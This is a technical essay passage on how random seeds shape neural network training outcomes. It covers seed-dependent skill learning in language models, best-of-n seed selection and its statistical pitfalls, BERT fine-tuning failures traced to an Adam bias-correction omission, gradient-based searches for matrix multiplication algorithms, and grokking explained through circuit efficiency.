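### Qwen models with a new last layer

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, and gave new random weights to the last attention layer and the output head (the part that turns internal values into word predictions). They then trained all the weights on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

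| Model | Share of MMLU data | Results across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around or above 25% |

Random guessing would give 25%, so a model near 0% is not producing valid answers. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether the model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, though some runs in the upper group also recovered part of the original model's knowledge.

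The loss on MMLU also showed separate groups at the 10% mixture. Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. If the true distribution had a single peak, results this far from one would occur less than once in a thousand times. The loss also showed groups at the 5% mixture, where accuracy did not because nearly all the models scored about zero.

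The larger model also split into groups when the share of MMLU data was much lower, so greater size shifted the range where chance matters but did not eliminate it. The larger model's reliability at 10% may be partly due to longer training, since it made five passes through the data and the smaller model made two.

Unlike independently pretrained models, all 80 runs started with the same weights in all the other layers, including whatever those layers already contained about language and the subjects of the questions. The seed could affect only how a damaged model recovered. Full pretraining might produce more variation, since every layer would start out different, or less, since it would be much longer and use far more varied data. The results show that the two groups can occur in a real language model, but they provide little evidence of how often pretraining produces them.

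### Models trained from scratch

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the model has to move "does" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer on every question in the training data. The data also included statements that the model had to copy, and some of these had a structure that favoured the correct rule.

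With three layers, the models clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences where the rules disagree. With six layers, most of the 80 seeds reached 100%, but some scored 0%. Larger models applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they learned still varied by seed. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all the copied statements favoured the correct one.

For models pretrained on ordinary text, the best evidence comes from the ten seeds of each Pythia size. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each model a sequence followed by a repeat missing its last item, and checked whether the model's top prediction was that item. All ten seeds learned this at 160 million and 410 million weights, but some of the smaller models never did. The successful runs learned it at different times, and larger models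 learned it earlier on average. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the correct token also rose abruptly, so the jump does not depend on counting only the top prediction.

Each task consisted of a single prompt, which weakens these results. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the copying task, only seven of the ten largest models got all of them right. A model may therefore have a skill and still fail on a particular prompt.

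Baherwani and colleagues also suggest why larger models are more likely to learn these skills. The skills require attention heads to focus on a few specific tokens, and each head may learn the right pattern independently. If each head had a 5% chance of learning it, at least one would succeed in 34% of runs with 8 heads and 81% of runs with 32. In their experiments on artificial tasks, adding heads consistently lowered the final loss, which fits this idea. But many skills needed several heads working together, so the real calculation would be more complicated.

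### A hundred versions of BERT

Researchers had found large differences between seeds well before this work. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the pretrained model BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs.

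A model can do well on MNLI with the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. McCoy and colleagues therefore also used HANS, a test set with many sentence pairs for which such shortcuts give the wrong answer. The table shows results for five types of pair in which the first sentence does not imply the second.

| Type | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
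|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
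| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the runs near 0% were using the shortcut almost every time. Even the best runs were far from reliable, and none of them could handle the passive. The scores on the first four types are spread over a wide range, so this table alone does not show two separate groups.

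Later work found such groups by looking at the weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between the weights of pairs of trained text classifiers in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). Some pairs had a high loss barrier between them and others had none, which sorted the models into clusters. On MNLI, one cluster behaved as though word order did not matter, while another used some sentence structure. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), dividing McCoy and colleagues' 100 models by these clusters gives essentially the same groups as dividing them by their scores on HANS pairs with overlapping words.

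McCoy and colleagues had suggested that the loss has many equally good local minima, so small random differences decide which one the model reaches. The barriers support this explanation. The shortcut works so well on MNLI that the loss does little to push training out of the shortcut's basin.

### Why total loss still agrees

Even when individual skills depend on luck, the total loss usually doesn't vary widely across seeds. Zhao and colleagues plotted the training loss of 80 seeds of their language model and found a single smooth peak, although the same kind of experiment gave separate groups on MMLU.

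In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, a short set of notes, the LessWrong user kh argues that different runs reach similar losses because of the law of large numbers. On this view, a network could learn many separate structures, and each run learns any given one with a certain probability. The loss roughly adds up the effects of what the run learned and what it missed, so chance differences between runs average out. kh disagrees with the explanation that all runs come close to the best possible network.

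Suppose there are 1,000 equally valuable skills, and each run learns each of them independently with probability 0.7. The number learned then has

mean = 1,000 × 0.7 = 700

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 14.5

About 95% of runs learn between 672 and 728 skills, so their losses are very similar. Yet each run misses about 300 skills that it could have learned. The chance that a run learns all 1,000 is 0.7¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵⁵. Even the best of 10,000 runs would typically learn only about 756.

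In the same example, the total is not bimodal even though each skill is either present or absent. One skill changes the total by only one unit, which is too small to notice among the random differences in the other 999. If one skill counted 100 times as much as each of the others, the totals would fall into two groups about seven standard deviations apart. A single smooth peak therefore suggests that the loss is not dominated by any one skill that only some seeds learn.

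Baherwani and colleagues connect their results to a similar model by Eric Michaud and colleagues, in which networks learn many discrete skills, called quanta. Networks learn each skill suddenly, but the many jumps add up to a smooth curve as models grow.

kh makes an exception for the training loss of heavily overparameterised networks, where gradient descent can reach the optimum. He also argues that training mostly finds structures it can build in small useful steps, which a later section covers.

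Similar losses are therefore not good evidence that a network is optimal. But the 1,000 skills and the probability of 0.7 are made up, so the argument does not show that the networks are far from optimal. Every run might instead learn the same 700 skills because the other 300 are impossible for a network of that size, and the losses would again be similar.

We can tell these cases apart by comparing the errors of equally good runs. If the skills are independent, two runs will have 490 skills in common, both will miss 90, and each will have 210 that the other lacks. If the remaining 300 are impossible to learn, both runs will learn the same 700.

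McCoy and colleagues' results on ordinary MNLI pairs lie between these extremes. Each run got about 1,570 of the 9,815 pairs wrong, and all 100 runs got the same 526 wrong. So about a third of a typical run's errors were common to every run, and at least one other run got each of the remaining pairs right. Some of the 526 pairs arguably have wrong labels, so these errors may not all reflect missing skills.

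*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full predictions of five Pythia models of each size, trained with different seeds. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, the models' predictions became much less alike, although every model's loss kept falling. Their predictions should have become more alike if all the models were approaching a perfect predictor of text. Larger models then slowly became more similar again, but the smallest models ended up about as different from one another as they had been before training. Predictions for rare words differed most.

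This fits the idea that runs improve by learning different things, at least in small models. It also suggests that larger models miss fewer things by chance. But Fehlauer and colleagues measured differences in probabilities, which can come from many small errors as well as from whole skills that one model has and another lacks.

### Are the skills independent?

The averaging works less well if skills tend to succeed or fail together. With n skills, each learned with probability p, and an average correlation of r between pairs of skills,

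variance of the number learned = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

For 1,000 skills and p = 0.7, this gives:

| Average correlation | Standard deviation of the number learned |
|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0 |
| 0 | 14.5 |
| 0.01 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 146 |
| 1 | 458 |

If many skills depended on the same lucky component, total losses would vary far more than if the skills were independent. A correlation of just 0.01 between skills more than triples the spread of total losses.

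Some correlation between skills is likely, because different skills can share parts. In the largest Pythia models, Baherwani and colleagues identified the 16 attention heads that contributed most to each of several copying prompts. The sets for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets. A run that fails to develop the shared heads will probably do poorly on many prompts.

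Whole runs can also go wrong, like the two Pythia runs in which van der Wal and colleagues found loss spikes. Jordan found a clearer case when he fine-tuned two sizes of BERT on a small paraphrase dataset 1,000 times each. He estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. Runs of the larger model that did well on one half of the data also tended to do better on the other half.

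Skills may also compete. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small models cannot fit everything in their training data, so learning one skill can crowd out another. kh mentions the similar possibility that each run learns a roughly fixed number of structures. If every run learned exactly 700 of the 1,000 skills, the total would not vary and the average correlation between pairs of skills would be −0.001, although each run would still miss 300 skills.

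Similar losses across seeds make a strong positive correlation among most skills unlikely in ordinary stable training. They cannot confirm that skills are independent, because competition between skills would make the losses even more similar. A direct test would measure hundreds of separate skills in hundreds of independently pretrained models. Zhao and colleagues had enough seeds but tested only a few skills, and the Pythia models have only ten seeds per size.

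## Running many seeds and keeping the best

When only some seeds lead to a good network, an obvious response is to train many and keep the best. This works well if some runs solve the task and others fail, because enough attempts will nearly always include a success. It helps little if all the runs are about equally good and their scores differ by luck.

### Runs that either succeed or fail

Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n runs then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

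chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance that at least one of n runs succeeds, n has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single run succeeds. Springer and Kenyon found a success rate of 3 in 64 for minimal Game of Life networks, which would require 63 runs.

Three successes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, however, and the plausible range is 1% to 13%. At 13%, 22 runs would be enough, but at 1% it would take 299, and someone who stopped after 63 would have only a 47% chance of success. It is safer to keep going until a run succeeds, which takes an average of 1/p runs at a success rate of p, or about 21 at the measured rate. If no run has succeeded yet, the rate may be low or zero. Even 64 failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.6%.

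Training a wider network probably takes less compute. At three times the minimal width, more than half the runs learned Life, so five runs give at least a 97% chance of success. Each wide network has 3.4 times as many weights, so training five takes about as much compute as training 17 minimal ones, compared with 63 runs at the minimal width. The wide network would still need pruning, which Bibin and Dereventsov mention as a way to obtain small or even minimal networks. Pruning is untested here and would add some retraining.

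Raising p, the chance that a run succeeds, can save more than either method. When Springer and Kenyon trained their minimal networks on boards with the best density of living cells, 14% succeeded, which reduces the number of runs needed from 63 to 20.

### Scores that vary continuously

Most networks get a score rather than a pass or fail, and the highest of n scores tends to rise with n even if every network is equally good. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest-scoring network appears to be 0.5 points better than average.

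To find out how much of this lead is real, we can test the winner on a second set of examples. If the two sets of scores have equal spread and a correlation of r, the expected lead on the second set is r times the lead on the first. The table uses r = 0.03, which is close to what Jordan's variance estimates imply for two halves of the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Runs | Expected lead of the best run (points) | Lead expected on new examples (points) |
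|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.023 |

Across seeds, the correlation between networks' scores on two test sets of equal size is the variance of their true accuracy divided by the total variance of their scores. It differs widely between the two sizes of BERT that Jordan fine-tuned. For the smaller model, the standard deviation was 0.80 points for observed scores and an estimated 0.21 for true accuracy, so the correlation is about 0.07. The 15% of seeds that scored highest on the validation examples beat the average on the test examples by only 0.09 points. For the larger model, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so the correlation is about 0.86. Picking the best seed therefore makes sense for the larger model but is nearly useless for the smaller one.

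Researchers can choose the best seed by its score on validation examples, but that score includes the luck that helped it win. To estimate its performance fairly, they need a separate test set of examples that were not used to choose the seed.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, simulated running many seeds and keeping the best, using 50 fine-tuned copies of BERT per data set. As they drew more copies and kept the one with the highest validation score, the expected validation score of the selected copy kept rising, but its expected test score eventually fell. They attribute the fall to overfitting the validation set. The limited pool may also have contributed, because with many draws the same copy is selected most of the time, and its test score may happen to be mediocre.

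### 2,100 fine-tuned copies of BERT

In the best-known study of the practice, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of BERT, which has 340 million weights, on four small or medium-sized language tasks. The 2,048 weights in the last layer started at random values, and the rest started at their pretrained values.

One seed determined these 2,048 weights, and another determined the order of the training examples. For three of the tasks, Dodge and colleagues trained every combination of 25 weight seeds and 25 order seeds, or 625 runs per task. For the fourth, they used every combination of 15 of each.

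| Data set | Task | Runs | Validation examples | Better of two earlier BERT results | Best run | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 625 | 409 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 6.1 |
| RTE | Does one sentence imply another? | 625 | 277 | 70.4 | 77.3 | 6.9 |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 625 | 1,043 | 62.1 | 67.6 | 10.1 |
| SST | Is a film review positive? | 225 | 873 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 0.28 |

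The scores are accuracies on RTE and SST, the average of accuracy and a related measure on MRPC, and a correlation multiplied by 100 on CoLA. On MRPC, the best copy of BERT scored higher than the published results of three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Dodge and colleagues therefore warned that comparing models only by their reported scores can mislead, because some of the difference may come from how many runs each team tried.

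These are all validation scores, so the best run's score is partly luck. Jordan's formula gives a rough estimate of how much. With 277 examples and 70% accuracy, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and the best of 625 equally good runs would score about 7 points above average. That is as large as the entire gain on RTE. Luck probably accounts for less than that, since the formula predicts about twice the spread that Dodge and colleagues saw on SST, but the best run should still be expected to score below 77% on new examples.

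On the three smaller data sets, some runs failed, doing about as well as always giving the most common answer. These failures account for much of the large spread in results, and avoiding them is the main benefit of running several seeds.

Fixing either seed hardly reduced the variation. On MRPC, the standard deviation was 6.1 points overall, 5.8 among runs with the same starting weights and 5.9 among runs with the same data order.

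Dodge and colleagues also concluded that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst seeds differed significantly on every task, both for starting weights and for data order. But they picked the best and worst seeds after seeing the results, then compared them as if they had chosen them in advance. With 25 seeds there are 300 possible pairs, and the most different pair will often look significant by chance. If we correct for this, only two of the eight comparisons remain clearly significant: starting weights on MRPC and data order on SST.

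Their other evidence is stronger. One set of starting weights came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. If ranks were random, the chance of any seed doing this well on all four tasks would be under 1%. Fine-tuning on RTE takes only about 470 steps, so the starting weights may have an influence that longer training would remove.

### Stopping weak runs early

Many failures were visible early. On the three smaller data sets, a run's rank partway through the first pass over the data predicted its final rank well. On SST, it did so only after two of the three passes.

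Dodge and colleagues therefore proposed to start t runs, pause them all after a fraction f of the training, and finish only the p most promising (here p is a number of runs, not a probability). The cost, measured in full runs, is

tf + p(1 − f)

On MRPC, the best plan for a budget of 20 full runs was to start 41 runs and stop all but 11 after 30% of training (41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20). Across budgets and data sets, it usually worked well to stop some runs after 20% to 30% of training and finish about half as many as the budget would allow without early stopping.

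The improvement over finishing every run was small but fairly consistent. Dodge and colleagues chose the best plan for each budget using the same runs on which they measured the improvement, so someone who has to choose a plan in advance may see a somewhat smaller improvement.

### Why the BERT runs failed

Two later studies found that most of these failures were avoidable. BERT's developers had used a version of Adam that didn't correct for starting its running averages at zero, and several popular libraries copied that version. Zhang and colleagues list Dodge and colleagues' study among those that used it.

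The omission makes the early steps too large. On the first step, m is 0.1g and √v is about 0.032|g|, so the uncorrected step is about 3.2 times as large as it should be. This factor rises to about 6.5 by the tenth step, then shrinks slowly and is still about 1.6 at the end of a 470-step run. Training can recover over a long run, which fits the observation that fine-tuning on large data sets is fairly stable.

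Zhang and colleagues trained 50 seeds per task with each version. Without the correction, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing. With it, results varied much less, and Zhang and colleagues recommend just five to ten runs. Training for longer also helped, as did resetting the weights in BERT's top layers to random values. Doing both raised the average RTE score from 69.5% to 73.1%.

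In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) examined the failed runs. The gradients in the lower layers had shrunk to almost zero, and the training loss stayed at the level of random guessing. Gradient descent had ended in a poor valley of the loss surface, separated by a barrier of higher loss from the valley that successful runs reached.

Mosbach and colleagues found that failed runs depended more on the number of training steps than on the size of the data set, which many researchers had blamed. They cut three data sets to 1,000 examples each and trained 25 seeds on each. With the usual three passes, many more runs failed than on the full data. When they trained for as many steps as on the full data, only one run failed across all three data sets.

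To fix this, they restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The table compares their recipe with the original, using 25 seeds for each.

| Data set | Original recipe: mean | Original recipe: best | New recipe: mean | New recipe: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 65.3 |

On RTE, an average run with the new recipe does as well as the best of 25 runs with the old one. It takes 20 passes through the data, compared with 75 for the 25 old runs combined. The best-of-25 score is also partly luck, so this comparison understates the new recipe's advantage. In this case, running many seeds worked around a fault in the optimiser but took more compute than fixing it.

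### Searching for algorithms

Selecting the best run is much safer when the result can be checked exactly, as in the search for faster ways to multiply matrices. The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. Such methods form weighted sums of the entries of each matrix, multiply these sums in pairs, and take weighted sums of the products. A network can have exactly this structure, so gradient descent can search for the weights.

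In *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, Andreini, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) did this for 3×3 matrices. The best known method for multiplying two such matrices uses 23 multiplications, and nobody knows whether 22 would be enough. The researchers made seven runs for each number of multiplications and counted a run as successful if its loss fell below 0.001.

| Multiplications allowed | Successful runs |
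|---|---|
| 16 to 21 | 0 of 42 |
| 22 | 1 of 7 |
| 23 | 4 of 7 |
| 24 | 5 of 7 |

The runs fell into two groups, with no losses between about 0.0004 and 0.011. The success rate at 23 is uncertain because there were only seven runs, but Veit Elser had earlier reported about 64% in 1,000 trials with a different training rule. At that rate, three runs would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

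The success with 22 multiplications would be a major discovery if it were exact, so Andreini and colleagues refined the best runs further. With 23 multiplications, the error fell to the limit of the computer's precision while the weights stayed small. With 22, the error fell only as the weights grew, with no sign of levelling off, which suggests that these runs relied on large terms that nearly cancel rather than on an exact method. A low loss was therefore not enough to show that a run had found an exact method.

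Restarting also stopped working at the next size, 4×4 matrices, where none of the random starts reached a solution. Training recovered exact-looking solutions only when it started from slightly altered copies of a known method with 48 multiplications.

That 48-multiplication record for matrices of complex numbers came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has a language model modify the better ones and scores the results with an evaluator. For matrix multiplication, each program searches using gradient descent. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that the evaluator runs each program on several matrix sizes with several seeds, and scores it first on the smallest number of multiplications found and also on the share of runs that achieved it. The resulting programs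 matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a later search for a tighter bound on how fast the number of arithmetic operations must grow with matrix size. Each run took about five hours on one graphics processor, and results improved when each new program began with its parent's best solution instead of a fresh start. The final check used exact fractions to rule out rounding errors, so the validity of the result does not depend on how many attempts came before it.

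### Which runs to study and which to report

Interpretability researchers often analyse only the runs that learned the task, since a network that failed has no solution to explain. For example, *When the Gradient Sees Rank* (2026) examines four converged runs of a small network that stores information in a 16×16 matrix. In all four, the part of the matrix that handled the eight stored items came within 2.4% of the ideal solution, while the rest differed a good deal between seeds. These results are good evidence of what successful runs have in common, but estimating how often training succeeds also requires the number of failed runs. For another experiment, the paper acknowledges that its records keep only one value per setting and don't show how much seeds differed.

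Keeping only the best seeds is more harmful when the aim is to show that one method beats another. If a team trains ten seeds and reports the average of the best three, the reported score will be about 1.1 standard deviations above the true average. A rival method averaged over all its seeds will look worse even if it is equally good. In reinforcement learning, where scores vary a lot between seeds, Peter Henderson and colleagues criticised this kind of reporting in 2018. A fair report gives the number of runs, the spread of their scores and the rule for selecting runs, and treats both methods alike.

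Dodge and colleagues suggest reporting results more fully by plotting the expected score of the best run against the number of runs, so that readers can compare two methods at the same number of runs. If a share F(v) of single runs scores v or less, the best of n runs scores v or less with probability F(v)ⁿ. The curve should use the test scores of runs selected on validation data, as in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, or it will keep rising through luck.

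### Repeating the largest runs

Developers of the largest language models seldom repeat pretraining because a second run doubles the cost. If results follow a bell curve, the better of two runs is on average only 0.56 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of ten is 1.5 better. Average losses vary little between seeds in stable training, so even choosing the best of ten runs would improve the loss very little. Developers could use the same computing power to train a larger model or train on more data, which improves the loss more predictably.

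This reasoning applies to the average loss. For a particular skill that only some seeds learn, a second run might make a large difference, but developers would have to know which skill they wanted and pay for the whole run again. Adding training data for that skill is usually cheaper. Developers can also test a recipe first by repeating small runs, although a large model may not succeed at the same rate as a small one.

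### Combining runs instead of choosing one

An ensemble averages the predictions of several trained networks. This often improves accuracy more than picking the best network, because different networks' errors can partly cancel out. When Jordan trained image classifiers without random alterations of the images, single networks averaged 87.5% accuracy and a large ensemble reached 91.2%. When he kept the alterations but removed 80% of the training images, single networks had the same average accuracy and varied less from run to run, but the ensemble reached only 89.8%.

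An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for every prediction. It can also do worse than the best single run if most runs fail in the same way, because their wrong answers outvote the correct ones.

Averaging the weights instead would give a single network of the original size, but this can fail badly when the runs end in different valleys. In the one-weight example from the first section, the average of the two minima is −0.04, which is close to the top of the ridge. The loss there is 0.98, far higher than at either minimum.

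### Counting steps to success

Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, propose to compare methods by the number of training steps they need to reach a chosen accuracy with 99% probability, counting restarts. They adapted the idea from John Koza's work in the 1990s on programs that evolve other programs. If a share P of runs reaches the target within i steps, the measure is

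steps to success = i × ln 0.01 / ln(1 − P)

with the number of runs (the fraction on the right) rounded up. Suppose 30% of runs reach the target within 100 steps and 80% within 1,000. Thirteen short runs take 1,300 steps in total, while three long ones take 3,000, so it is better to give up early and restart.

They argue that an average hides this kind of difference. Two methods can have the same average even if one solves the problem in half its runs and fails badly in the rest, while the other gives the same mediocre result every time and never solves it.

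Poli and Yilmaz tested 11 models on five small classification data sets, with 200 seeds for each setting and more than two million runs. One run was usually enough to reach modest accuracy targets, but many short runs with large step sizes often worked best for the highest targets. On data about *E. coli* proteins, a small neural network could reach 96% training accuracy in one run of about 500 steps, but reaching 99% took almost 500 runs and nearly 250,000 steps in total. Restarting from a new seed sometimes helped even for linear models, whose loss has no poor local minima, because a run with large steps can bounce around the minimum and its starting point affects how close it gets.

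The measure suits tasks such as Life or matrix multiplication, where success means an exact solution. It is less convincing for accuracy on validation data, because a run counts as successful if it reaches the target at any step, even if it does so partly by luck on those examples. One of the data sets, Iris, describes only 150 flowers, so each of the five validation sets has 30, and one flower changes the accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Poli and Yilmaz recognise this danger and call the highest accuracy that any number of restarts can reach the "cherry-picking limit". They recommend the highest accuracy that a single run reliably reaches as the realistic figure.

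The measure is also imprecise when successes are rare. With 200 runs, the lowest measurable success rate above zero was one in 200, which corresponds to about 920 restarts. A second success would halve that number. The measure also counts all steps equally, even though a step takes more compute in a larger network, so a large network can appear to need less compute than a small one only because it takes fewer steps.

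## Sudden changes of circuit during training

Continuing a stalled training run can be an alternative to restarting from a new seed. Some runs stay flat for a long time and then improve abruptly because one circuit inside the network replaces another. The best-known example is grokking, an often abrupt rise in test performance long after the network has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2021, in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic and similar tasks.

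### One run from start to end

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed one such run in detail. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest. Each step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch (a full pass through the training data). Weight decay shrank each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that received no gradient from the training examples would halve in about 700 steps.

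The network fitted the training pairs early, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. The finished network used the Clock algorithm described earlier, with five circles, each with its own frequency. Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could separate the waves at those five frequencies from everything else in the network's output, and do the same for earlier stages of the run. This gave them two measures of progress:

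- Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves that belong to the Clock algorithm remain. It measures how well the general circuit would do alone.
- Excluded loss is the training loss after removing the five frequencies. It measures how well the network would do on the training pairs without the general circuit. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so removing five hardly affects them.

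| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the general circuit grew while the training and test losses barely moved. The rise in excluded loss shows that the network increasingly relied on this circuit, even for pairs it had already memorised. The circuit had already formed by the time test accuracy jumped, and the remaining change was mostly the removal of memorised answers that interfered with it.

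A simple calculation shows how gradual growth can produce a jump. The network turns its scores into probabilities in proportion to e^score, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Suppose the general circuit adds G to the correct answer's score for every pair. The memorised circuit adds M to the correct answer for training pairs, but to some wrong answer for test pairs. If G slowly replaces M while their sum stays at 20, the results with 113 possible answers are:

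| G | M | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 0.0000002 | 16 | 0% |
| 5 | 15 | 0.0000002 | 10 | 0% |
| 8 | 12 | 0.0000002 | 4 | 0% |
| 12 | 8 | 0.0000002 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 18 | 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.000002 | 100% |

The training loss never changes, and test accuracy goes from 0% to 100% as G passes 10. In a real network, G and M vary from pair to pair, so the rise takes longer.

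The change inside Nanda and colleagues' network was gradual, but its speed varied. The restricted loss fell faster once grokking began, and the sum of squared weights fell smoothly until cleanup, when it dropped sharply.

They repeated the run with four other seeds. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400 but went through the later phases at different times. A researcher who stopped all five at the same epoch could therefore find that some had generalised and others had not. All five used the same algorithm, though with different frequencies, and the four new networks needed only three or four frequencies each.

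An important limitation of these measures is that researchers usually derive them from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this limitation as typical. Nanda and colleagues also say they had no way to predict when a jump would happen.

### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

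A network that already fits its training data perfectly seems to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it still has one because the full loss includes a penalty on the weights:

loss = error on the training data + (α/2) × sum of squared weights

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. Once every training answer is right, the network can still reduce the error by scaling up its scores, which makes its answers more confident. That requires larger weights, which the penalty discourages. A circuit that produces large scores from small weights gets more benefit for the same penalty, and Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient. To compare circuits, they scale them all to the same average score and measure the norm of their weights (the square root of the sum of squares). The circuit with the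 lower norm is more efficient. This is efficiency in the size of weights, not their number.

In their account, grokking happens only if the task has both a circuit that generalises and one that memorises, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

They tested whether these conditions are enough in a small simulation, with scores combined as in the calculation above. In a network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c to the power κ. So if a circuit has norm P when its score is 1, then for a score of s

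sum of squared weights = P² × s^(2/κ)

In the simulation, P was 1 for the general circuit and 2 for the memorised one, and κ was 1.2. The table gives the penalty for a total score of 10 on the training data with these values.

| Score from the general circuit | Score from the memorised circuit | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 185.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 73.1 |
| 8.9 | 1.1 | 42.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 46.4 |

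All four rows have the same training error, but the network that only memorises has four times the penalty of the one that only generalises. When κ is below 2, the mixture with the lowest penalty keeps a little of the memorising circuit, because the first bit of score from any circuit adds little penalty. When κ is 2 or more, the penalty is lowest with the generalising circuit alone.

To make the general circuit slow, Varma and colleagues wrote each circuit's strength as a product of two numbers. The first began at 0 for both circuits, and the second began at 1 for the memorised circuit and 0.005 for the general one. The slope for each number is proportional to the other number, so the general circuit's first number initially grew 200 times more slowly. The general circuit took about 2,500 steps to become significant, then replaced the memorised circuit, and the test loss fell. When they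 made the general circuit less efficient than the memorised one, it never grew. When both circuits initially grew equally fast, the test loss fell immediately.

The simulation shows that the three conditions are sufficient, but the researchers built the slow start into it. The questions they leave open include why general circuits take longer to form in real networks.

### The critical amount of data

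A general circuit also works for new examples, so adding training data should not make it any larger. A memorised circuit has to store almost every new example separately. Suppose each stored example adds m to the memorised circuit's sum of squared weights, and the general circuit needs a sum of g to produce the same scores. The two sums are then equal at g/m examples. Varma and colleagues predict a similar crossing point without assuming linear growth. Generalising becomes more efficient than memorising above this point, which they call the critical dataset size.

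To measure separately how large the weights must be for memorising and for generalising, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so many pairs that the Clock algorithm produced over 95% of the output. As the data grew, memorising needed larger weights to reach the same score, but generalising did not. Seeds also made a large difference, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones. The researchers suspect that many circuits can carry out the same algorithm with weights of different sizes, perhaps because they use different frequencies, and that the initialisation determines which circuit a run finds. If so, two runs that have both grokked may differ in efficiency even though both have perfect test accuracy.

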